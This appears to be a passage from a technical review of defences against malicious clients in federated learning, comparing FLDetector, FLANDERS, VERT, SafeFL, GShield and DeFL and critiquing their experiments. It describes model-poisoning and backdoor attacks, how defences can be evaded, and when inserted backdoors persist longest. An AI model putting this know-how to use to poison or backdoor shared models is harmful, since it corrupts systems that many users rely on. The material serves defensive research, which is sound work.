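*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* tests FLDetector on five image datasets with non-IID data. All clients take part in every round, 30 per cent are malicious, and the attacks run throughout training. The trim attack manipulates updates directly to lower overall accuracy. The scaling attack trains a backdoor and enlarges the resulting update, and the distributed backdoor attack splits the backdoor's trigger among several clients. The table gives the percentage of clients that FLDetector classified correctly.

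| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | FEMNIST | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 52 | 63 | 59 | 68 |
| Trim | 96 | 99 | 93 | 79 | 83 |
| Scaling | 100 | 94 | 90 | 79 | 84 |
| Distributed backdoor | 89 | 90 | 91 | 79 | 87 |
| Trim and distributed backdoor | 87 | 91 | 89 | 70 | 84 |
| Scaling and distributed backdoor | 69 | 70 | 88 | 75 | 83 |

A server that trusted every client would score 70 per cent under attack and 100 per cent without one. FLDetector usually does much better under attack, but when every client is honest it flags between 32 and 48 per cent of them. A server that used it as a precaution would therefore discard much of the data from honest clients.

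The good results against the two backdoor attacks seem to contradict Jia and colleagues, since both attacks start from poisoned data. The test probably succeeded because the attackers also enlarged their updates, which it can detect, as in the fourth row of the scalar example. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues leave the size of the update unchanged by default so that malicious clients are hard to detect during training.

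Accuracy can be misleading, as the combined trim and backdoor attack on STL-10 shows. The paper reports an accuracy of 70 per cent for FLDetector, but it also lists a false positive rate of 100 per cent and a false negative rate of zero, which would mean an accuracy of 30 per cent. The figures agree only if the two error rates were swapped, and the same swap reconciles FLDetector's other results. If so, FLDetector detected none of the malicious clients on STL-10 and scored 70 per cent by classifying every client as benign.

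FLDetector did far worse in a second test, reported in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series Anomaly Detection* by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), who developed FLANDERS. They gave FLDetector the number of malicious clients and had it flag that many. When 20 per cent of all clients were malicious, about 20 per cent of the flagged clients were too, and when 80 per cent were malicious, about 80 per cent of the flagged clients were. Choosing clients at random would give the same result.

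However, their simulation picks the malicious clients afresh in every round. FLDetector averages its scores over many rounds (20 in this test), so it assumes that the same clients stay malicious. The test shows that FLDetector fails when this assumption is false, but not how well it works on non-IID data when the malicious clients stay the same.

### FLANDERS

FLANDERS learns its prediction from recent rounds instead of deriving it from the curvature of the loss. The server places the local models of a round side by side in a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one row for each of $d$ parameters and one column for each of $n$ clients. It then assumes that

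$$\Theta_t \approx A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B,$$

which statisticians call a matrix autoregression. The $d \times d$ matrix $A$ describes how each parameter depends on all the parameters one round earlier, and the $n \times n$ matrix $B$ describes how each client's model depends on those of all the clients. Because of $B$, the prediction for one client draws on what the others sent, so FLANDERS is not purely a test of a client against its own past.

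In each round, the server takes these steps.

1. It fits $A$ and $B$ to the most recent rounds by alternating least squares. It holds $B$ fixed and solves for the best $A$, then holds $A$ fixed and solves for the best $B$, and repeats this 100 times.
2. It computes the predicted matrix $\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$.
3. It scores each client by the squared distance between the client's actual and predicted columns.
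4. It keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores and combines their models with any aggregation rule.
5. Before the next fit, it replaces the column of each rejected client with that client's previous model or with the global model.

Without the replacement in the last step, a client that sent two similar poisoned models in a row would look predictable the second time. The replacement also lets a client that returns to honest behaviour regain a good score at once. If a client did not take part in the previous round, the server instead measures how far its model is from the current global model.

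Gabrielli and colleagues tested the assumption that honest clients are more predictable than malicious ones. They trained on MNIST for 50 rounds with one honest and one malicious client and measured the mutual information between each client's consecutive local models, which is high when one model reveals much about the next. It was significantly higher for the honest client under all four attacks tested. The evidence was strongest for random noise and weakest for *A Little Is Enough*. With only one client of each kind, the experiment cannot show how much honest clients differ in predictability.

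### Results for FLANDERS

In the main experiments, 100 clients with non-IID data all took part in each of 50 rounds. Two of the four attacks, labelled "optimised" and "Min-Max" in the table, search for the most damaging update that a defence might still accept. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, when 80 per cent of the clients were malicious.

| Dataset and defence | Random noise | *A Little Is Enough* | Optimised | Min-Max |
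|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain average | 18 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| MNIST, FLANDERS and average | 75 | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10, plain average | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, FLANDERS and average | 33 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100, plain average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, FLANDERS and average | 9 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

With no attack and no filter, plain averaging reached 86 per cent accuracy on MNIST, 35 on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100, where guessing among the hundred classes gives 1 per cent. FLANDERS therefore recovered nearly all the accuracy possible with this training set-up, but the CIFAR models were weak even without an attack.

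FLANDERS identified every malicious client without rejecting an honest one when 60 or 80 per cent of the clients were malicious. When only 20 per cent were malicious, it did so against three of the attacks but not against the optimised one. On MNIST, 13 per cent of the clients it rejected under that attack were malicious, fewer than random choice would give. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that the optimised attack makes much larger changes when malicious clients are numerous, on the false assumption that these clients will get past the server. The larger changes can make the attack easier to detect.

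These results depend on information that a real server would not have. Gabrielli and colleagues present FLANDERS as working without knowledge of the number of malicious clients, but in their experiments they set $k$ to the exact number of honest clients. A server that set $k$ too high would admit malicious updates even if its ranking were perfect.

With no malicious clients, the same setting makes $k$ equal to the number of participants, so the filter should reject nobody. Yet on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 34 per cent with Multi-Krum alone and 44 per cent with FLANDERS added. If the setting applied in those runs too, differences of up to ten points between defences may be due to chance.

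Gabrielli and colleagues also tested FLANDERS with 20 clients, five of which were malicious and imitated the server's predictions. FLANDERS bases these predictions on 500 randomly chosen parameters. When the attackers guessed the wrong parameters, FLANDERS with Multi-Krum still did at least as well as Multi-Krum alone. When they knew the right ones, adding FLANDERS lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 25 to 10 per cent with averaging and from 23 to 10 per cent with Multi-Krum, probably because the server rejected honest models and kept the malicious ones that matched its predictions. The defence therefore depends on keeping the choice of parameters secret.

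FLANDERS is also less useful when clients take part rarely. In a small test with ten clients, two of them malicious, accuracy on MNIST was 92 per cent when all ten took part in each round, 83 per cent when five did and 75 per cent when two did. Gabrielli and colleagues accept that in cross-device training the server would mainly compare clients' models with the current global model, and they expect FLANDERS to do about as well as Krum-like methods in that setting.

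### VERT

For each client, VERT trains a small neural network to predict the client's next update. In round $t$, the server takes these steps for every participating client $k$.

1. For each earlier round $\tau$ in a window of $m$ rounds, it combines the client's update with the global update,
$$x_k^\tau = u_k \odot g_k^\tau + v_k \odot g^\tau,$$
where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The weights $u_k$ and $v_k$ determine how much each entry of the two updates counts, and the server learns them during training.
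2. A fixed projector $P$ compresses the result to $s$ numbers. Wang and colleagues use 128 for MNIST and 256 for the CIFAR datasets.
3. The server trains the weights and a predictor $f_k$ so that the output for one round matches the compressed update of the next:
$$\min_{u_k,\,v_k,\,f_k}\ \sum_{\tau=t-m}^{t-2} \big\| f_k\big(P(x_k^\tau)\big) - P\big(g_k^{\tau+1}\big) \big\| .$$
4. It predicts the current update from the previous round and computes the cosine similarity between prediction and reality:
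$$\rho_k = \cos\Big( f_k\big(P(x_k^{t-1})\big),\ P\big(g_k^t\big) \Big).$$

The server then keeps the $\kappa$ clients with the highest similarity and combines their updates by averaging or with Krum.

With a window of ten rounds, the predictor has only nine examples to learn from. On MNIST, the predictor and the weights together have 92,832 trainable parameters per client, so the predictor could easily memorise its examples. Wang and colleagues train for only five passes through them, which may limit memorisation.

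Under a random-noise attack with IID data, the similarity was close to 1 for honest clients and between 0.86 and 0.88 for malicious ones. The similarity for malicious clients is surprisingly high, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the predictor may have learned the statistical distribution of the malicious updates.

A simpler explanation is that the projector and the predictor both end in a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. Two unrelated lists of positive numbers still point in roughly the same direction. If the entries of each vary by 38 per cent around their average, for example, the similarity is $1/(1+0.38^2) \approx 0.87$. A value of 0.87 therefore need not mean that VERT predicted the noise at all.

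VERT also makes less use of a client's own past than its description suggests. When the server rejects an update, it stores the global update in its place so that malicious updates cannot corrupt the training. It does the same when a client misses a round. With 80 participants and $\kappa = 15$, the server replaces 65 of the 80 updates in every round, so most of the stored history is copies of the global update. If the server has rejected a client throughout the window, it effectively tests whether the client's update resembles recent aggregates. An honest client with unusual data then loses the benefit of being compared with its own past updates.

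### VERT under 80 and 90 per cent malicious clients

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 clients over 200 rounds. The server selected 80 clients per round when 80 per cent of the clients were malicious, and 90 when 90 per cent were. Each selected malicious client attacked with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise behaved honestly.

The attacks were random noise; model replacement, which enlarges malicious updates until they dominate the average; Min-Max, which pushes against the direction of the honest updates; and *A Little Is Enough* with a shift of one standard deviation. The table gives the model's highest accuracy, in per cent, with IID data. The first number in each cell is for 80 per cent malicious clients and the second for 90 per cent. A single number means that both results were the same after rounding.

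| Dataset and attack | Average | Krum | Median | FLDetector | VERT and Krum | VERT and average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise | 16.5 / 16.4 | 51.0 / 49.6 | 27.6 / 31.9 | 11.2 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 15.2 | 58.3 / 81.1 |
| MNIST, replacement | 12.1 / 11.4 | 42.1 / 58.8 | 14.2 / 12.7 | 10.0 / 12.4 | 50.8 / 50.9 | 19.0 / 12.5 |
| MNIST, Min-Max | 9.6 / 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 59.6 / 63.8 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
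| MNIST, *A Little Is Enough* | 11.4 / 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 62.1 / 42.5 | 12.4 / 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 12.4 / 12.0 | 13.4 / 19.4 | 17.2 / 12.2 | 13.6 / 11.3 | 20.7 / 20.8 | 32.4 / 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10, replacement | 22.2 / 25.5 | 12.6 / 20.2 | 24.9 / 21.5 | 10.1 / 12.6 | 19.3 / 18.1 | 34.3 / 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Min-Max | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.3 / 15.0 | 10.2 / 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, *A Little Is Enough* | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 15.7 / 18.1 | 10.0 / 17.3 |
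| CIFAR-100, noise | 1.9 / 1.7 | 3.5 / 3.2 | 1.9 / 1.8 | 1.3 / 1.6 | 3.9 / 3.1 | 2.5 / 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100, replacement | 1.1 / 1.0 | 2.4 / 2.9 | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 / 3.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Min-Max | 3.3 / 3.1 | 2.6 / 2.4 | 2.4 / 2.1 | 1.1 / 1.2 | 3.6 / 4.1 | 3.8 / 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100, *A Little Is Enough* | 1.2 / 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 / 3.4 | 3.3 / 3.5 |

On MNIST under the Min-Max attack, VERT with Krum reached about 60 per cent accuracy, while every other defence was no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, VERT beat the other defences if the server followed it with the right aggregation rule, but the best accuracy was 36.5 per cent. On CIFAR-100, no defence produced a usable model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the dataset and the small number of honest clients, but they don't report accuracy without an attack, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

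FLDetector's performance was close to chance throughout. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their attacks starting almost at once, because FLDetector needs many rounds without an attack (50 in its original paper) to estimate the Hessian. That cannot be the whole explanation, since FLDetector often worked when 30 per cent of clients were malicious and attacked from the start. The much larger fraction of malicious clients in their tests probably matters too, because the server estimates the Hessian from aggregates that those clients dominate.

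VERT's advantage was less consistent on non-IID data. The next table compares its two versions with the best result among the other four defences, again with 80 and 90 per cent of clients malicious.

| Dataset and attack | Best other defence | VERT and Krum | VERT and average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise | 35.6 / 32.1 | 16.5 / 19.9 | 75.0 / 74.1 |
| MNIST, replacement | 13.5 / 14.4 | 11.4 / 17.3 | 38.2 / 63.8 |
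| MNIST, Min-Max | 10.0 / 10.6 | 18.9 / 17.7 | 10.4 / 10.4 |
| MNIST, *A Little Is Enough* | 10.0 / 10.0 | 11.4 / 15.4 | 11.4 / 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 17.2 / 20.1 | 11.1 / 18.6 | 33.6 / 30.4 |
| CIFAR-10, replacement | 27.9 / 21.2 | 14.2 / 13.9 | 24.0 / 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Min-Max | 10.0 / 10.0 | 10.7 / 17.3 | 10.7 / 14.5 |
| CIFAR-10, *A Little Is Enough* | 10.0 / 10.0 | 16.7 / 17.1 | 10.7 / 11.9 |

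VERT with averaging still resisted random noise, but neither version reached 20 per cent against Min-Max or *A Little Is Enough*. On MNIST with IID data, VERT with Krum had reached 42 to 64 per cent against those two attacks.

### Prediction followed by a single-round rule

VERT with Krum works because the two methods remove different malicious updates. Krum fails when malicious updates are in the majority, but VERT can first reduce their share. If three of the 15 selected updates are malicious, Krum's condition $n \ge 2b+3$ requires only nine updates, so Krum can reject the three. If the server averaged the updates instead, a single enlarged update from a model replacement attack would be enough to ruin the result.

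Krum also has a drawback, because it uses only one of the selected updates. When the malicious updates were random noise, averaging all the updates VERT selected usually gave a better model. A server would therefore have to know the attack to choose the better version. Choosing averaging under the Min-Max attack, on MNIST with IID data, would have reduced the best accuracy from about 60 to 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues advise only that the rule should suit the situation.

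FLANDERS can be run before a single-round rule in the same way. Bulyan alone does not work with 80 per cent malicious clients, but after FLANDERS it reached 82 to 89 per cent accuracy on MNIST. FLANDERS had removed every malicious client in its detection tests at that fraction, so these runs show that the two rules are compatible, but not that Bulyan would catch malicious clients that FLANDERS missed.

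### How the design of the experiment helps VERT

Wang and colleagues criticise Krum for needing to know the number of malicious clients, and they state that VERT does not need this. Yet they set $\kappa$ to 15 when the server could expect 16 honest clients in a round, and to 8 when it could expect 9, so these settings contain almost exactly that information.

The task is also easier than it looks from those numbers, because malicious clients behave honestly in a tenth of their appearances. On average, a round contains about 22 honest updates in the 80 per cent case, of which the server has to find 15, and about 17 in the 90 per cent case, of which it has to find 8. If all malicious clients attacked in every round and the server kept $\kappa = 15$ in the 90 per cent case, it would have to accept about six malicious updates even with perfect predictions. If no client were malicious, the server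 would discard at least 65 honest updates per round in the 80-client case with the same setting.

Reporting the highest accuracy reached also makes every defence in the tables look better, including VERT. A model that reached 60 per cent in round 40 and then collapsed would still be recorded as 60 per cent. A real server would need test data to identify and keep the best version. The training curves, unlike the maxima, would show whether VERT kept the model stable.

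The attacks begin in round 3, so every client is honest in the first two rounds. VERT uses plain averaging in those rounds, then trains its predictors on the results. It needs far fewer clean rounds than the 50 that Wang and colleagues attribute to FLDetector, but it still relies on a trusted starting point.

Some of the figures also look unstable. Under a random noise attack on MNIST, VERT with averaging scored 81.1 with 90 per cent malicious clients but 58.3 with 80 per cent. Against model replacement, it did much better with non-IID than with IID data. The tables give no spread over repeated runs, so small differences between the defences are weak evidence.

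### Memory and running time

Predicting full updates directly is impractical for large models. Wang and colleagues calculate that even the simplest predictor for a model with ten million parameters would take 400,000 gigabytes, because every output would depend on every input. With VERT's projector, the server instead trains $2d$ weights and $3s^2$ predictor parameters per client, so the total grows in proportion to $d$ rather than $d^2$.

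The table compares the average time per round in seconds with 80 clients. Only VERT's times are measurements.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the trained model | 21,840 | 62,006 | 1,744,963 |
| VERT, measured | 4.1 | 11.8 | 99.9 |
| FLANDERS with full matrices, estimated | 266 | 1,767 | 1,031,716 |

Wang and colleagues could not run FLANDERS at this size because they calculated that it would need 15 gigabytes of memory for CIFAR-10 and 11,300 for CIFAR-100. They instead estimated its running time by multiplying VERT's by the ratio of trainable parameters in the two methods. Their estimate for CIFAR-100 is about 12 days per round. The MNIST figure matches the same calculation, so it also appears to be an estimate.

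These estimates describe a version of FLANDERS that Gabrielli and colleagues did not use on large models. With 500 sampled parameters and 100 clients, $A$ and $B$ have only 260,000 entries in total. By Wang and colleagues' method, FLANDERS would then take about 0.15 seconds per round on MNIST, less than VERT. However, parameter counts don't reliably predict the relative running times of such different algorithms. Wang and colleagues also write that the FLANDERS experiments used a graphics card with 964 gigabytes of memory, but Gabrielli and colleagues report a card with 24 gigabytes in a machine with 64 gigabytes of main memory.

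A filter that samples parameters cannot detect changes in those outside the sample. Gabrielli and colleagues have not yet studied how the number of sampled parameters affects protection.

VERT's server must store full updates despite its projector, because the learned weights act on the updates before compression. Ten rounds of updates from 100 clients for the CIFAR-100 model take about 7 gigabytes at four bytes per number. FLANDERS can store just the sampled parameters.

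### SafeFL and the history of the global model

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* proposes SafeFL, a method in which the server stores the global models of the first 25 to 30 rounds and uses them to build an artificial test set. The server keeps no record of individual clients.

In those early rounds, the server groups the clients' models by similarity and averages only the largest group. It then creates 100 artificial training examples and adjusts them thousands of times. Each time, it picks a stored global model, trains it on the artificial examples for 15 steps, compares the result with the global model from 15 rounds later, and changes the examples to bring the two closer together. The finished examples need not resemble any client's data, as long as honest and malicious models perform differently on them.

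From then on, the server measures the loss of every local model on the artificial examples. One version of SafeFL keeps the models whose loss is no higher than the median. The other version groups the models by loss and keeps the largest group.

SafeFL compares clients within a round, using a standard derived from earlier rounds. It ignores client labels, so the error floor for rules that ignore them still applies. It also depends on an honest majority, both when it builds the artificial examples and when it chooses the largest group of losses. A malicious majority in the early rounds could corrupt the test set, which the server builds only once.

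The version that groups losses classified 94 to 100 per cent of clients correctly under the trim, scaling and distributed backdoor attacks, and 98 to 100 per cent without an attack. The median version's figures are harder to believe. If it rejects half of the clients when 30 per cent are malicious, it can classify at most 80 per cent correctly, but the paper gives figures of up to 100 per cent. This discrepancy is also a reason for some caution about the paper's figures for FLDetector.

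### Measuring harm with stored updates

A server needs some outside standard to tell harmful updates from merely unusual ones. Jia and colleagues propose FLForensics, which gets this standard after training, when someone discovers an input that the model misclassifies because of a backdoor. The server then looks for the clients that caused the mistake.

During training, the server saves the global model and all client updates in selected rounds $\Omega$. Suppose the model wrongly gives input $x$ the label $y$. The server computes an influence score for each client,

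$$s_k = -\sum_{t \in \Omega} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w^t)^\top g_k^t ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for giving $x$ the label $y$, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, and the sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part. The score is high if the client's updates pushed the model towards the mistake. A client with poisoned data could pass FLDetector's test and still get a high score here.

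Honest clients can also have high scores if much of their data has the label $y$, because their updates make that label more likely for any input. The server therefore computes a second score with an input unrelated to the backdoor. Honest clients with many examples of $y$ score high on both inputs, while malicious clients should score high only on the first. The server groups the clients by their two scores to separate the malicious clients from the honest ones.

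Jia and colleagues prove that malicious clients have higher influence scores than honest ones, but they assume that malicious updates lower the loss on the backdoor input at least as much as honest updates do, which is close to assuming the result. They acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice and rely on experiments. They report that FLForensics traced malicious clients accurately in tests on five datasets. The method cannot prevent the damage, and it works only if the server has kept updates from rounds in which the malicious clients took part.

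## When the attack happens

How well a history-based defence works depends on when the attack happens, because a client's earlier updates may be honest, malicious or a mixture, and may differ from what the client sends now. Single-round rules avoid this problem. For example, the median treats a malicious update in round 500 exactly as it would in round 5. But the damage a malicious update does also changes during training, so timing matters even when the server keeps no history.

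### Attacks from the first round

In the first round, the server can only compare the clients with each other, which is all that a single-round rule ever does.

If the server compares clients on their accumulated gradients, starting early gives the attackers little advantage, because every malicious update widens the gap between its sender and the honest clients. The attack does some damage to the model before the gap is wide enough to detect, but the record of gradients remains useful.

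An attack that starts early does far more harm to a defence that compares each client's updates with its own past ones, because later updates are judged against malicious ones. A client that trains on poisoned data from the first round never deviates from its earlier behaviour. Wang and colleagues attribute FLDetector's poor results in their tests to early attacks of this kind.

### Clean warm-up phases

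Some defences assume that nobody attacks at first. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) starts training with a "Safe Round", in which the server learns what honest updates look like while no clients are malicious. Despite its name, this phase lasts 5, 10 or 15 rounds in the paper's tests.

1. In each round of the safe phase, the server takes the part of every update that belongs to the model's last layer and computes how similar these vectors are in direction.
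2. It splits the clients into two groups by similarity, treats the larger and denser group as honest, and updates the model with that group alone.
3. It records the mean and standard deviation of the similarity scores in that group. At the end of the phase, it averages these figures to get a fixed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
4. In every later round, it computes a similarity score $s_k$ for each client and accepts the update if $|s_k - \mu|/\sigma \le z$, where $z$ is a preset limit.

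The server keeps no record of individual clients. Like SafeFL, GShield judges the current round's clients by a standard from earlier rounds.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with 50 clients, half of which took part in each round, on two network-traffic datasets and two image datasets. The data were non-IID, and malicious clients relabelled their examples of one class as another. The table shows the recall for the attacked class (the percentage of its test examples that the model still classifies correctly) when 25 per cent of the clients were malicious. The first number in each cell is for GShield and the second is for the best of four other defences (Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and a clustering method called FLAME).

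| Dataset | 5 safe rounds | 10 safe rounds | 15 safe rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (traffic) | 76.8 / 0.2 | 75.2 / 0.9 | 62.3 / 2.4 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (traffic) | 83.7 / 59.9 | 90.0 / 56.6 | 91.2 / 58.1 |
| FashionMNIST (images) | 92.3 / 88.8 | 90.2 / 88.8 | 94.0 / 93.7 |
| EMNIST (images) | 97.9 / 87.3 | 91.9 / 87.0 | 88.4 / 86.9 |

GShield performed best in every case, by a wide margin on the traffic data and often by a small one on the images. A longer safe phase did not reliably help it, since recall rose with the length of the phase on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but fell on CIC-Darknet2020 and EMNIST.

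These results do not show what happens when the assumption is false, because the malicious clients joined only after the safe phase had ended. Sameera and colleagues write that GShield needs no prior knowledge of the attackers, but it does need to know that they will stay away for the first five rounds. If a few malicious clients did take part in the safe phase, the grouping in step 2 might still exclude them. Otherwise, their updates could shift $\mu$ or increase $\sigma$, and the server would use the faulty standard for the rest of training.

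A standard learned from honest clients may still go out of date. The updates of two honest clients resemble each other when the true gradient is large compared with the noise. If the gradient and the noise are equally large in every parameter, the expected cosine similarity is about 0.5, but once the gradient has shrunk to a tenth of the noise, it is about 0.01. A server that learned its standard in the first five rounds might then reject honest clients. The image models trained for only 50 rounds, so the tests provide little evidence about longer runs.

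Clean starts are common in other experiments too. VERT's simulated attackers wait until round 3, and the test in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* includes a warm-up phase before the malicious client begins its attack. A clean start is plausible when a few hospitals that know each other train a model together, since an attack would probably begin with a later intrusion. It is much less plausible when anyone can install an app and join.

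### Early and late damage

Protecting the first rounds is most important if early damage lasts, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (2021) reports that a model trained on only part of the data in the initial phase ends up less accurate, however long it later trains on all the data. *DeFL* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that severe poisoning in this phase also does permanent harm. *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks do more damage when the number of malicious clients varies during training.

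DeFL treats a round as critical if a measure based on the size of the gradients has risen by at least 5 per cent since the previous round. In critical rounds, the server discards every update that its outlier test flags. In other rounds, it only reduces the influence of flagged clients, using the weight

$$p_k = \frac{h_k}{h_k + a_k},$$

where $h_k$ counts the rounds in which client $k$ passed the test and $a_k$ those in which it failed. Both counts start at 1.

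DeFL's own experiments give little support to the idea that these rounds need special protection. When Yan and colleagues raised the threshold from 5 to as much as 50 per cent, the server treated fewer rounds as critical, yet final accuracy did not fall significantly. They attribute this to the weights, which still limit the influence of flagged clients. That is plausible early in training, because a client that fails its first three tests has a weight of only 1/5. But because the weights were still active, the experiment cannot show whether unchecked early poisoning would have done lasting damage.

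Experiments that poison only part of the training show the effect of timing more directly. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) tested false labels on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with 50 clients, five of them malicious. The server sampled five clients per round for 200 rounds and used plain averaging. When the malicious clients took part only before round 75, recall for the attacked class dropped, recovered quickly after they left, and ended about where it would have been without an attack. In a few CIFAR-10 runs, recovery took an extra 50 to 100 rounds.

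When malicious clients took part only from round 75 onwards, recall swung sharply from round to round, and in one CIFAR-10 example it ended about 10 percentage points below that of a clean model. Final recall depended heavily on whether the last round included any malicious clients. If it did, recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if it did not. In the worst case, when malicious clients labelled coats as shirts, recall was 51.5 per cent instead of 89.6 per cent.

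With five malicious clients among 50, about 42 per cent of rounds include at least one, so chance largely determined the quality of the final model. A server with trustworthy test data could reduce this risk by keeping the best of the last few models.

*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Later clean training corrected the effect of poisoning in the first 120 rounds, while poisoning in the last 60 rounds was more effective. The paper adds that an attack can also start too late, because it usually needs several rounds to take effect.

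The two sets of findings are compatible. A model that lacks part of the data learns nothing from the missing examples, whereas in the label experiments nine out of ten clients were honest and kept supplying correct examples throughout. The recovery may therefore not extend to larger malicious fractions, strongly non-IID data or attacks on all classes at once. But when only a small minority of clients have false labels, poisoning in the last rounds does more damage than poisoning in the first.

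### Attacks after a long good record

Late attacks can do so much damage that a slow response is dangerous. A single-round rule responds at once because it doesn't take clients' past behaviour into account.

In DeFL, a client's good record can delay the response to an attack. A client that has passed 50 tests has a weight of 51/52, or 0.98. If it then fails ten tests in a row outside the critical rounds, its weight is still 51/62, or 0.82, and it must fail 50 before its weight drops to one half. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, the server sampled 32 of 128 clients in each of 200 rounds, so a client would appear only about 50 times in the whole training run. DeFL's formula counts old and recent behaviour equally, so it responds more slowly than reputation scores that fade, such as FLARE's.

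Averaging gradients over all of training has a similar effect. Suppose a server using ByzantineSGD's first statistic removes a client once its gradient total after $k$ rounds is more than $12\sqrt{k}$ away from the honest totals, and a malicious client's total falls behind by 1 per round. If the attack starts in the first round, the server removes the client after 144 rounds. If the client first behaves honestly for 1,000 rounds, the server removes it about 458 rounds after the attack starts, because the limit has grown to allow for 1,000 rounds of honest noise.

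With worker momentum, by contrast, a good record does not protect a client that turns malicious. The client can send a false running average immediately, but the server applies the same rule to that vector as to everyone else's.

A long honest record is most useful when the server tests a client against its own past. If someone takes over a hospital's computer in round 500, the server can use 499 honest updates to predict the next one, and a sudden change stands out even if the hospital's data are unusual. A gradual change is harder to detect. FLANDERS and VERT refit their predictions to recent rounds, so a client whose updates drift slowly enough to pass each test may shift the predictions too.

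### A backdoor inserted in one round

An attacker may need only one round to insert a backdoor. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes an attack in which a single malicious participant, selected for one round, immediately made the model produce the chosen error almost every time. There would be no record of that client's misconduct until the damage was done.

A single-round rule stops a one-round attack only if the malicious update stands out from the others. Worker momentum does not change this, because the malicious client can put the whole change into the vector it sends in that round. Safeguard is at a disadvantage because it removes the client only after the malicious update has entered the model.

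Tests that compare a client's updates with its own past updates can help if they act on the current update, as those in FLANDERS and VERT do. FLDetector instead averages each client's scores over a window of rounds. If the window is 20 rounds, an error of 10 in one round raises the average by only 0.5, which may not be enough to distinguish the client from honest ones.

If a backdoor gets into the model, excluding the client afterwards does not remove it; only further training can. *Neurotoxin* (2022) explains why most backdoors fade once the attacker leaves. A backdoor depends on particular parameters, and honest updates may erase it when they change those parameters. The longer honest training continues, the less likely the backdoor is to survive.

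How quickly a model forgets a backdoor depends on when the attacker inserted it. In a word-prediction task, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* found that the model soon forgot backdoors from the earliest rounds, when it was still learning patterns common to all clients. Backdoors inserted after 1,000 rounds, about 90 per cent of the way through training, tended to last a long time. According to the paper, this is because honest updates by then mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data. Many deployed models keep training after they have converged, so attackers can have this opportunity for as long as the model is in use.

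Measurements of how long backdoors last vary widely. *STAIN-FL* (2026) counted how many rounds the backdoor still worked at a given rate after an attack ended. The table gives the range over 20 configurations.

| Backdoor success rate | Rounds after the attack |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | 1 to 10 |
| At least 40% | 13 to 27 |
| At least 30% | 110 to 170 |
| At least 25% | 272 to 387 |

This backdoor therefore lasted either a few rounds or a few hundred, depending on what success rate counts as dangerous. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a more persistent backdoor. Its success rate stayed high for over 1,000 rounds of honest training after the malicious clients left, having taken part for 400 rounds, while two older backdoors gradually faded.

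The effect of false labels in the 2020 experiments faded much faster than this. A likely reason is that honest clients have many correctly labelled examples of the attacked class but few examples containing a backdoor's trigger, so their training directly counteracts false labels but not backdoors.

### Intermittent attacks and thin rounds

Malicious clients may also attack in only some rounds. This does not weaken a single-round rule as long as the fraction of malicious clients stays low enough in each round.

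That condition can fail by chance, even if the fraction among all clients is safe. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculate how often this happens. If $M$ of $N$ clients are malicious and $n$ clients take part at random, the probability that exactly $b$ of them are malicious is

$$\binom{M}{b}\binom{N-M}{n-b}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}.$$

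With 20 malicious clients among 100 and ten clients per round, at least half the participants are malicious in about 2.5 per cent of rounds. The chance of at least one such round in 100 is about 92 per cent. Krum's condition $n \ge 2b+3$ allows at most three malicious clients among ten and fails in about 11 per cent of rounds. Maric and Abbas stress that such a round breaks the guarantee but does not necessarily ruin the model.

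The risk increases if malicious clients take part more often than honest ones. If 20 per cent of clients are malicious and take part twice as often as the rest, they make up a third of the participants in an average round. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, greater participation by malicious clients late in training led to recall losses of more than 20 per cent. Maric and Abbas recommend that the server skip or delay rounds with too few participants, where the malicious fraction varies most. The server can do this by counting participants, without keeping a history.

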